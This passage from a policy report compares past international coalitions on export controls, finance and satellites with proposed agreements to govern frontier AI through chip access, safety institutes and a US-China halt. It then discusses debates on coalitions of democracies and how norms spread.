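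Sixteen years later, in September 2008, the members made an exception to that condition for India, which had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. After India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export guidelines, the group adopted an American proposal to let members sell nuclear fuel and equipment to India's inspected civilian facilities. Some members were reluctant, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that condemned the decision, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had spoken against it.

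The members left the general rule in place and adopted a separate policy for India. This was easier than rewriting the rule, but it showed other governments that a state could obtain the benefits of the NPT without joining it. India then applied to join the group in 2016, and China has opposed its entry. The consensus rule therefore did not stop one powerful member from getting an exemption for a friendly country, though it does let another powerful member block that country's membership.

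The G7 countries formed a similar group for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in 1987. Under its strictest controls, members have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight limit was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, which suited the group's original focus on nuclear weapons. In 1992, the members extended the group's purpose to chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter. They now also license exports of missiles with a range of at least 300 km whatever their payload, though under looser rules.

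Of the 28 countries that have joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) since 1987, 25 did so between 1990 and 1998. Only South Korea, Bulgaria and India have joined since then. MTCR's *Membership* lists effective export controls and a lasting commitment to non-proliferation among the factors in admission, but every member must also agree to admit an applicant. Italy reportedly held up India's application in 2015 during a dispute over two Italian marines. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* argues that formal criteria would make it harder to block applicants for unrelated reasons, but concedes that a larger group might find it harder to reach consensus.

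A country can also follow the MTCR's rules without joining, and the group lists four that do. They lose little by staying out, since MTCR members have affirmed that membership gives no right to buy technology from one another. Members do help set the rules and receive information about suspicious buyers. They also promise to consult a member that has refused a sale before making the same sale themselves. This protects a cautious exporter from losing business to a less cautious one. Coordinated pausing tries to solve the same problem for AI developers.

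MTCR members can narrow the regime's controls without changing its text. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer apply the strictest controls to drones flying below 800 km an hour, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. This eased exports of American drones such as the Reaper. Removing those drones from the list would have required the consent of all 35 members, but the United States could reinterpret the rule alone because the MTCR has no body that checks compliance.

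### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. It had 16 members at first, counting the European Commission, and 28 by 1992. Indonesia became its fortieth member in 2023. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, most through regional bodies linked to it.

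Pressure on outsiders explains much of that reach. In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories. Members told their banks to take extra care with business from those places, and banks elsewhere often did the same or cut ties. The listed governments passed new laws, and by October 2006 the list was empty. The FATF has since used a "grey list" for countries that have agreed to fix their failings and a "black list" for the most serious cases.

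Listed countries could still become members later. Russia was on the first list in 2000, left it in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. Israel was on the same list and became a member in 2018. The FATF could also respond when a member's conduct changed, and it suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

The Financial Action Task Force's original 40 recommendations dealt with drug money. In 1996 members extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes, and in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, they added terrorist finance. In 2012 they added the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and by 2019 the standards also covered businesses that trade cryptocurrencies. Each addition used the same basic system, in which banks identify customers and report suspicious payments, so it was easier to add a subject than to create a separate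 institution for it.

The evidence that outsiders changed their laws is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced crime. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers seeking anonymous companies and wrote to thousands of firms that set up such companies. Firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich OECD countries. The FATF's founders had thus spread a rule that firms in some of their own countries often ignored.

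### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, dealt with growth by making its first agreement temporary. Eleven countries signed it in August 1964. The United States then had a large lead in satellites and rockets, and its company Comsat got 61% of the ownership and votes and managed the system. European governments disliked this arrangement, but they wanted to use the satellites and could not yet build their own.

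The interim agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, with a target of 1970 for them to take effect. Intelsat had more than 60 members when the conference opened in 1969. The talks lasted until 1971, and the permanent agreement entered into force in February 1973, about three years late. It created an assembly in which every state had one vote, capped any member's share of the governing board's votes at 40%, and phased out Comsat's role as manager.

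The date guaranteed the early members a chance to renegotiate, and they used it to reduce the founder's power. It did not force anyone to finish on time. The interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the United States lost little by negotiating slowly. A sunset clause would have put more pressure on the United States, but it would also have carried the risk of stalling described earlier.

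Each new member made Intelsat's network more useful to the others, an advantage that few safety agreements share. Intelsat had more than 140 members when it became a private company in 2001.

But not every country accepted American terms. The Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners didn't use them to compete with Intelsat. This restriction strengthened Europe's case for building its own rocket, Ariane. States cut off from advanced chips could likewise build their own alternatives.

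### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949 the United States and six Western European countries formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty, but members agreed on common lists of goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item.

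CoCom's members argued about its scope throughout. European governments wanted more trade with the East than the United States did, and CoCom shortened its lists of controlled goods in 1954 and 1958. Its controls on sales to China were stricter than those on sales to the Soviet Union until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, despite CoCom's unanimity rule, and other members followed.

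CoCom's members had let their allies veto their exports because they feared the same enemy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, few of them still saw a reason to allow this, and they ended CoCom on 31 March 1994. They kept their national export controls while they negotiated a successor.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries set up in 1996, was broader and much looser than CoCom. Its members included Russia, which had been CoCom's main target. Members would agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and report some of their sales, but each would decide for itself what to export, and no member could veto another's exports.

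Changes to the lists still require consensus. In 2013 the members added software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict ordinary work such as sharing information about software flaws, and the members did not agree on narrower wording until 2017. Agreement became harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can block any change, including controls on goods that other members want to keep from Russia.

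Some members have responded by acting outside the group. In September 2024 the United States put its own controls on quantum computers and certain equipment for making advanced chips. It then waived individual licences for many exports of these goods to countries with equivalent controls. Several allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, had already introduced such controls. A country joins this smaller coalition by passing a similar law, so Russia has no vote. Wassenaar still publishes a common list, but it no longer decides the limits on some of the most important technology.

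### What came before growth, and before stagnation

Membership grew most where joining made an immediate difference to a country. Montreal Protocol members could trade in the controlled chemicals, and poor members could get help paying to replace them. Intelsat members could use the satellites. The FATF had influence mainly because being on its lists harmed a country, so even outsiders that could not join adopted its rules.

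The export groups offered less, and political change did more to enlarge them. Most MTCR members joined in the decade after the Berlin Wall fell, when former Soviet allies and neutral countries were building closer ties with the West. Growth has slowed since then, partly because most exporters that could easily qualify are already members. The main countries still outside are difficult cases, such as China for the MTCR and India for the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

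Coalitions usually took on new subjects after a shock. India's nuclear test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the group's dual-use controls, and the September 11 attacks led the FATF to take on terrorist finance. In each case a group or a draft plan existed before the shock. For example, American officials had proposed talks among nuclear suppliers in March 1974, two months before India's test. The Montreal Protocol is the main exception, since its parties receive scientific and technical assessments at least every four years and made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Regular reviews therefore seem able to prompt some of the changes that elsewhere followed a shock, provided that the reviewers' findings can lead to a binding decision.

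A consensus rule is most damaging when a member is also a target of the coalition's controls. In Wassenaar since 2022, some members have wanted controls that would apply to Russia, which is itself a member. Consensus by itself does not explain stagnation, since the FATF also decides by consensus and has changed its standards repeatedly, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol have managed without a vote. The presence of a rival does not explain it either. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because both superpowers wanted to prevent other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

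These cases fit the earlier argument that small groups grow when outsiders have something to gain by joining, but they are too few and too different from one another to test it properly. The Montreal Protocol, for example, combined trade bans, aid, binding adjustments and cheap substitutes, so we cannot tell which of them was essential.

### How much can AI coalitions learn from them?

All seven coalitions lasted long enough to leave a record, which makes small beginnings look more promising than they are. The Conventional Arms Transfer talks, for example, began in 1977 as discussions between the United States and the Soviet Union about joint limits on weapons sales, and collapsed a year later. They never produced a secretariat or a list of members, so collections of successful models tend to leave them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*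 (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition that would also start with two rival powers, so the failed talks are at least as relevant to it as Intelsat is.

Verification is easier for chemicals than for AI. Scientists can measure gases in the atmosphere without anyone's permission, and they have found that emissions of one, HFC-23, don't match what countries report. The measurements don't immediately identify the source, so the parties are looking for sites for more monitoring stations. A training run leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors could count chips or monitor electricity use, but they would need access or good intelligence to learn what the chips were computing. Inspectors can also miss a secret programme in a country they already inspect, as they did for years with Iraq's nuclear programme.

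Speed is an even larger difference. A Montreal adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect, even if nobody objects, because of the two six-month periods. If the largest AI training runs grow fourfold each year, as in the earlier example, they would quadruple between the proposal of a new limit and the date it took effect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took from 2010 to 2013 to fully review its lists, which led to 54 amendments. Over three years, training runs growing at the same rate would become 64 times larger. An AI coalition could copy binding adjustments, but it would have to shorten the notice periods or let technical staff make some changes themselves.

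Restraint would also cost AI developers more than it cost the large chemical companies. CFCs were one of many products for those companies, some of which could profit from selling the replacements. Frontier models are the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The FATF lets banks keep most of their business if they check their customers, so it is a better precedent for rules on testing and incident reporting than for a pause. Intelsat is a weak precedent for either because it existed to provide a service.

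The supplier groups also differ from a pause in that their members restricted what they sold to others but kept their own missiles and nuclear weapons. A coalition to protect model weights or limit chip exports would resemble them, but an agreement among leading AI states to slow down would require members to restrict their own AI development. Of the seven, only the Montreal Protocol required its leading producers to stop making a valuable product, and it did so when substitutes were becoming available.

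Maas and Villalobos caution in *International AI Institutions* that proposals based on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much global governance has changed. They find that states now often prefer to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions, and that the United States increasingly uses non-binding agreements instead of treaties. That makes an informal group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group easier to start today than a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, although the Protocol had the better procedure for updating its limits.

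## How would proposed agreements grow beyond their founders?

The coalitions of the last century grew most when joining gave a country something it could not get outside. Most designers of AI agreements count on access to advanced chips as this incentive, because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model and very few companies can make them. They disagree about which states should start. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would begin with the United States and its democratic allies. Belfield would allow chip exports to any state whose AI regulation an international agency had certified. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would need both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the same two countries lead a halt.

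| Proposal | Founders | What draws others in | How members treat outsiders | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The US and its democratic allies | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Deny them chips and high-risk models | Members, by negotiating standards |
| Certified chip access | Governments that already regulate or test frontier AI | The right to import advanced chips | Deny them advanced chips | Governments set thresholds, and an agency develops safeguards |
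| Conditional AI safety treaty | Must include the US and China | Trade and shared benefits | Possibly restrict trade with them | Government safety institutes |
| MIRI's draft | The US and China | Permission to own and make AI chips | Deny them chips, then use sanctions and, as a last resort, force | A technical body, subject to either founder's veto |

### A bargain among allies

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named Chips for Peace after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, following common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. Each government could decide how to treat models without dangerous capabilities. The states that gained most from AI would share the gains with other members, especially poorer ones, through subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Members would also keep high-risk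 systems away from non-members by controlling chip exports and protecting model weights from theft.

Each commitment supports the others. Shared benefits compensate states for the burden of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting the members that regulate. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept all the commitments. He also wants the likely recipients of benefits to help design the commitments from the start, which would partly answer the objection that latecomers resent rules they had no part in writing.

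He warns that a state could collect the benefits of membership and then leave. Members can end subsidised access to a model when a state leaves, but they cannot easily recover chips or a copy of the weights. The safest benefits to offer are therefore those that keep the recipient dependent, which some governments will dislike. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions.

A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the organisation and reviewers from other members would check the results, much as FATF members review one another. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. This threat would work better on a country that buys chips than on the United States, because the other members could hardly cut the United States off from its own technology. O'Keefe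 suggests formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members. He also concedes that the scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, although governments may be tempted to go easy on their national champions.

He expected the export controls to resemble a new CoCom at first. Pax Silica now includes several of the chip-producing allies he was counting on, but it lacks the safety duties.

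### Chips for certified states

Belfield would make access to chips depend on regulation, both within countries and between them. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run, and a state without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

Belfield expects national regulation to become stricter in steps. Developers would first notify their government before a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment as well, and eventually they might need approval. They would also have to protect their models better. Belfield cites RAND's five-level security scale and reports that no company had reached the third level, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Finally, regulators could block a model's release until independent tests showed that it was acceptably safe.

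Auditors would also look for undeclared training runs. Belfield cites a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be being used for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and promote access to AI's benefits. Countries whose regulation it certified could buy chips. Because eligibility would depend on conduct, China could in principle qualify as easily as Canada. None of the existing coalitions of states applies such a test.

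The exporting states would have to honour the certificate. The United States restricts chip sales to China partly because it wants to stay ahead, and better Chinese regulation wouldn't remove that motive. If China expected the restrictions to stay regardless, the offer of chips would give it no reason to change its laws. The agency would also need authority over AI that no international body has today. Belfield thought the agency could grow out of the evaluators' network and the AI summits, but the network has since narrowed its mission to measurement.

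He argues for using chips because few companies make them. By his count, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce the rule, provided those particular governments agreed.

### Giving safety institutes the power to pause

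The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is "conditional" because development above a compute threshold could continue unless government safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would test a model at intervals during training, with access to some or all of its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the risk was acceptable, and if it couldn't, the state would have to make it pause.

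Private auditors would check how well developers managed risk and guarded their models. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and unlike some other proposals, it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. They could also add other measures, which would help because any fixed number becomes outdated. The threshold could change quickly because states would not need to negotiate an amendment each time. But governments appoint and fund these institutes, and the American one has already changed its purpose once to suit a new president. An institute that controlled the threshold would be a much more tempting target for political pressure than one that only publishes tests.

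Security rules create another difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The American institute would then test American models, a Chinese body would test Chinese ones, and each side would have to accept the other's results. When the proposal appeared in 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had found five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could do the inspections to reduce suspicion, but they do not say what would happen if two institutes disagreed about the same model.

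Scholefield and colleagues favour using benefit-sharing and trade to attract more members. They describe a scheme by Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation certifies states, and certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Staying out would cost a country more as more of its customers joined. Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive would be powerful if countries like the United States and China adopted such an agreement. A scheme that started with small markets might put little pressure on other countries to join.

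### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as they define it, until people know how to do it safely, which they expect could take decades. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that developers have already exceeded for many existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

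Members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored group could not easily break the ban. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods and better chips, so that gains in efficiency didn't undermine the caps.

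An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council could act only if both agreed, and each could veto the coalition's technical body. The Council could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. It could also invite states to join its debates and see sensitive information without giving them a vote.

Each new Council member would presumably get a veto, so a larger Council would find it harder to act. Scher and colleagues chose a small one to keep the agreement flexible, but this leaves other members with weaker rights. They could recommend amendments, while the Council could adopt them by itself. If a country such as India joined and the rules then changed without its consent, its only remedy would be to withdraw. To do so, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large groups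 of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Few large countries would find those terms attractive unless they shared the founders' fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that most eventually would, and that American and Chinese influence would bring in nearly all the rest.

Taiwan is a special case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its relationship with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

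The draft sets training caps in its text, but the technical body could propose new ones as methods improved. In an emergency, the body's director could change a cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either founder could therefore end a tighter limit by withholding its consent.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for any of this doesn't exist yet. They sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical, that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China. Both governments would promise, among other things, never to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before large training runs. Other countries could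 join by filing reports in the same format, well before anyone had to accept a cap. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have been planning resembles an early step on this route, though it commits neither government to the later ones.

### What outsiders could still do

Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips remotely in members' data centres, where monitors would check that the chips weren't used for banned training. They could also use existing AI models over the internet. Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off both kinds of access if they needed to put more pressure on non-members.

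This leniency makes sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous training rather than to punish. A hospital in a non-member country could keep using a model to read X-rays without making superintelligence any more likely. The leniency also weakens the incentive to join, because a country that only wants to use today's AI could get most of what it needs without joining.

An outsider that tried to build superintelligence would face much harsher treatment. Members would start with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any member could act on credible evidence, and the others would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards.

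Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective and lets the agreement set limits on it. For example, members could not use it as an excuse to take territory and would have to stop once the danger had ended. But the evidence would often be ambiguous. A new data centre might be running banned training or ordinary business software, and a government that ordered a strike by mistake could start a war. The threat would also be much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons, and several countries besides the two founders have them.

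### The analogy with wartime coalitions

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that two rival governments would put their rivalry aside and accept such an agreement, including the sacrifices it required, if they came to see superintelligence as a threat as serious as a common military enemy. It compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. In China, the Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

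MIRI prefers this comparison to the more common one with nuclear non-proliferation, which aims to keep an existing technology from spreading. The proposed agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence. MIRI also thinks deterrence would not be enough, because some powerful people will want superintelligence whatever the risk. The two countries need not be equally worried. MIRI imagines that one is fairly confident superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

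Bitter rivals have cooperated before, but often after an enemy had already attacked them. The Soviet Union, for example, had a non-aggression pact with Germany until Germany invaded. Scher and colleagues want governments to act on superintelligence before anyone has trained a dangerous system, so there would be no invasion to persuade them. MIRI grants that critics could object that the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer, it hopes soon enough, and that a data centre full of hostile AI is not so different from a hostile country.

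An AI coalition also differs from the alliance against Germany because each member could be tempted to secretly build what it had promised to prevent, and might believe that it could control the result. The draft includes inspections largely because of that temptation.

An agreement may also not last long enough. By MIRI's dates, the seven wartime coalitions it cites lasted between two and ten years, with a median of four. Venice left the Holy League against the Ottomans after two years by making a separate peace. An AI agreement might need to last for decades, through many changes of government and long periods in which nothing bad happened. Voters could take those quiet years as proof that the danger had never been real. MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and it wants members to use the time to work on problems that, once solved, would let the halt end.

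### A project among bridge powers

A different proposal from 2025 gives the founding role to "bridge powers", capable states other than the United States and China, which would build a frontier AI project together without waiting for either of those countries. They could write safety rules into the project from the start and admit new partners that accepted those rules. The attraction for a middle-sized country would be a share in a frontier model that it could not afford alone.

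Even a large group might struggle with the cost. Belfield, using projections from 2024, describes a possible training run in 2030 of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. It would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as the H100, 5 gigawatts of electricity and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He concludes that spending on this scale would exclude almost every company in the world. A dozen rich states could afford it, but they would have to maintain the funding through elections and recessions, and agree on where to put the data centres.

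Belfield also discusses a joint project, but one led by the United States with its allies. He argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than a race among companies or separate national projects, because the partners could concentrate frontier training in a few well-guarded sites. He proposes running a pilot, expanding it, absorbing the remaining projects and then seeking agreements with adversaries. A bridge-power project could have some of the same advantages for its own members, but it could not absorb the leading American or Chinese developers, so at first it would add another competitor to the frontier. Its effect on safety would depend on whether those developers copied its rules or simply tried to stay ahead of it.

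### If a leading AI power stays out

O'Keefe designed Chips for Peace so that it could start without China. Its members could make their own developers safer immediately, and could limit what Chinese developers built for as long as those developers needed foreign chips. The scheme depends far more on the United States than on China, because US companies design the best chips and run most of the largest cloud services. O'Keefe assumed in 2024 that the US government would want to lead on safety regulation, but it has since been recruiting other governments for a declaration in favour of lighter rules.

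Certified chip access also depends on Washington. The Netherlands and Taiwan control steps in chip production that no one else can perform, so they could in theory impose a safety condition without American support. But this would risk their relations with the United States, which protects Taiwan and is a close ally of the Netherlands. They might more realistically ask for safety conditions inside Pax Silica, where the United States already wants their cooperation (Taiwan's as an observer).

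Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty needs both leading powers to be effective. Scher and colleagues say the same about their own draft. They roughly estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025 and may have changed, but either delay would be much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues want.

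Of the five proposals, only a bridge-power project could begin with neither leader as a member, so it has the least power to restrain them.

### Once outsiders make their own chips

An offer of chips loses value as a country learns to make its own. Suppose full access to a coalition's chips is worth V to a state each year and following the coalition's rules costs it C. If the state can replace a share s of those chips from its own factories, and membership brings other benefits worth B, joining pays when

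(1 − s) × V + B > C

If V is 5, C is 2 and there are no other benefits, the state gains by joining until it can replace 60% of the chips. If membership also brings benefits worth 1, that limit rises to 80%. Shared benefits can therefore make the incentive to join last longer, but a state that could replace all the chips would join only if B alone exceeded C.

China is the obvious candidate for later admission. O'Keefe writes that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry, unless members admitted China. But by the time China no longer needed members' chips, the coalition would have lost its best means of persuading China to accept the rules. An earlier offer would be worth more to Beijing, but it would also give a rival advanced hardware that the rival could keep if it later left.

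MIRI's draft addresses part of this risk by treating chips and chip-making equipment differently. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, since a chip is useful for only a few years. Selling equipment would need the Council's consensus, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw, still able to make chips for many years. For countries that never join, the draft relies mainly on their fear of how members would respond. Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to make and own chips without a "protective response" from other states as a positive incentive to join. A country with its own chip industry would still have that incentive if it believed members would really attack its factories.

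Better training methods also weaken chip controls, even if an outsider's chip factories never catch up, because each year the outsider would need fewer chips to train a dangerous model. The draft's limits on research are meant to slow this progress, but they would not bind laboratories in non-member countries. Belfield, too, says that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered data centres, would make his proposals "much less motivating".

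Trade in AI products would be a more durable incentive for the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend. A country that makes all its own chips still wants foreign customers for its models, and a coalition with a large market can refuse to buy from developers that ignore the rules. The incentive would be weaker for a government that wanted AI mainly for its army or for use at home. Scholefield and colleagues expect verification to become harder as computing power spreads, so members might still be able to reward compliance after losing much of their ability to check it.

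The bridge powers' own dependence on chips is a weakness. Several likely partners make essential machines or parts, but American companies design the leading AI chips, and the US government could restrict their export. The project would be more secure if states other than the two leaders could make competitive chips, but that would also do the most damage to Chips for Peace and certified chip access.

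## Do bounded coalitions lead to a universal safety norm or obstruct it?

Most of the proposed agreements would start with a few states and leave the others for later. In essays from June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jordan Ryan, who writes about reform of the United Nations, disagreed about whether this approach could produce rules for everyone. Amodei argued that democracies should form a coalition and draw other countries in. Ryan replied that a worldwide danger requires rules that rivals and vulnerable states help to write.

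### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic rule permanent, so he cares a great deal about which states lead.

Members of his coalition would cooperate in six areas:

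- sharing chips and chip-making equipment with each other, and denying both to adversaries
- coordinating rules on cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control
- spreading AI's benefits, for example through common approval rules for new drugs
- defending each other with AI, including drones and cyberdefences
- rejecting AI-powered repression at home
- coordinating economic policy if AI causes widespread unemployment

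The coalition Amodei proposes would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. He writes that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join", but thinks the coalition would be worth having even if that never happened, because it would help democracies contain and outcompete repressive governments.

These terms go well beyond safety. A government could test its frontier models exactly as members do and still fail to qualify because of how its police use surveillance. China would also have to enter a defence partnership formed partly against it. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace also starts with democracies, but requires only commitments on regulation, benefit-sharing and exports from applicants. If a coalition wants its safety rules to become universal, it has good reason to separate them from its other aims, so that outsiders can adopt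 the rules without changing alliances.

### Ryan's reply

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation at home but objects to the international part of his plan. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan points out that the nuclear age also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and international inspections, which covered rivals as well as allies. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances.

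Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, and that a closed coalition would struggle with both. Inspectors need access to the places that pose the danger, including those in countries they distrust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. In Amodei's essay, developing countries appear only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic.

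Ryan would therefore start a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed states a central role in writing standards. He would draw on arms-control experience to design checks that work between rivals. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

His argument about verification supports including China more clearly than it supports including everyone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A coalition of democracies could therefore inspect most of that capacity if Washington allowed it. Adding China would bring the total to at least 90%, and the remaining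 countries would add at most 10%. The case for including those countries rests mainly on legitimacy, because they could be badly harmed even though they have little computing power to inspect.

The nuclear precedent doesn't quite fit either essay. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT to an 18-nation disarmament committee, and other states then pressed for changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty began with two rivals, so in that respect it resembles today's US–China talks more than a coalition of democracies or a General Assembly process.

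Ryan also raises an objection to his own view: in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. That would help with the technical problem, but the country with most of the computing power could still refuse the inspectors. Amodei's coalition has a practical advantage because its members could start testing models before the world agreed on inspections.

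The two positions have since moved closer. By September Amodei was also asking for worldwide coordination, particularly with China. He and Ryan still differ over whether democracies should write the rules first.

### How a small group's rule could spread

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a new standard. Once enough have adopted it, other governments follow in a cascade because they want their peers to see them as respectable. Eventually people take the standard for granted.

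Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. A cascade also depends on "critical states", without which the norm would not achieve its purpose. Around 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Countries that neither made nor used mines were not critical, but support from Britain and France, which had produced them, may have helped start the cascade.

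More than 80 countries, over a third of the UN's 193 members, endorsed the Delhi summit declaration, but it contained no rule on testing or releasing frontier models for other countries to adopt. Participation by the critical states also matters more for AI than it did for landmines. The landmine ban still protects people in the countries that joined, even though the United States, Russia and China never did. A norm on frontier models would lose most of its effect without the United States and China.

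A bounded coalition can help by developing a specific rule, testing it and publishing the results. The evaluators' network did this with its guidance on automated tests, which any government can now use without repeating the network's early mistakes. There is also some evidence that ideas about risk cross political divides. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that Chinese AI law uses risk categories, such as misuse and malfunction, from the international safety reports, which were written by experts the British government convened. China was not a complete outsider, since it had attended the Bletchley summit where work on the reports began, but it didn't have to join a Western coalition to use the categories.

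Founders also have to keep promoting a norm after they publish it. In May 2026, G7 ministers updated the system developers use to report on the Hiroshima code. According to Tanner and colleagues, the texts G7 leaders adopted a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process.

Pressure on outsiders to adopt a rule can help it spread faster if they can end the pressure by following the rule. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reports that leading Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on a statement in Venice in 2024, which suggested that governments could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global safety standards. A Chinese developer that lost access under such a rule could regain it by meeting the standards. It cannot end American chip controls by meeting safety standards, because those controls are not tied to safety.

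The other argument for starting small is that a few willing states can agree on deeper rules sooner. The San Francisco signatories have not yet agreed on such rules. A small coalition contributes little to a future norm if its members agree on chips and investment but leave safety for later.

### How a coalition could get in the way

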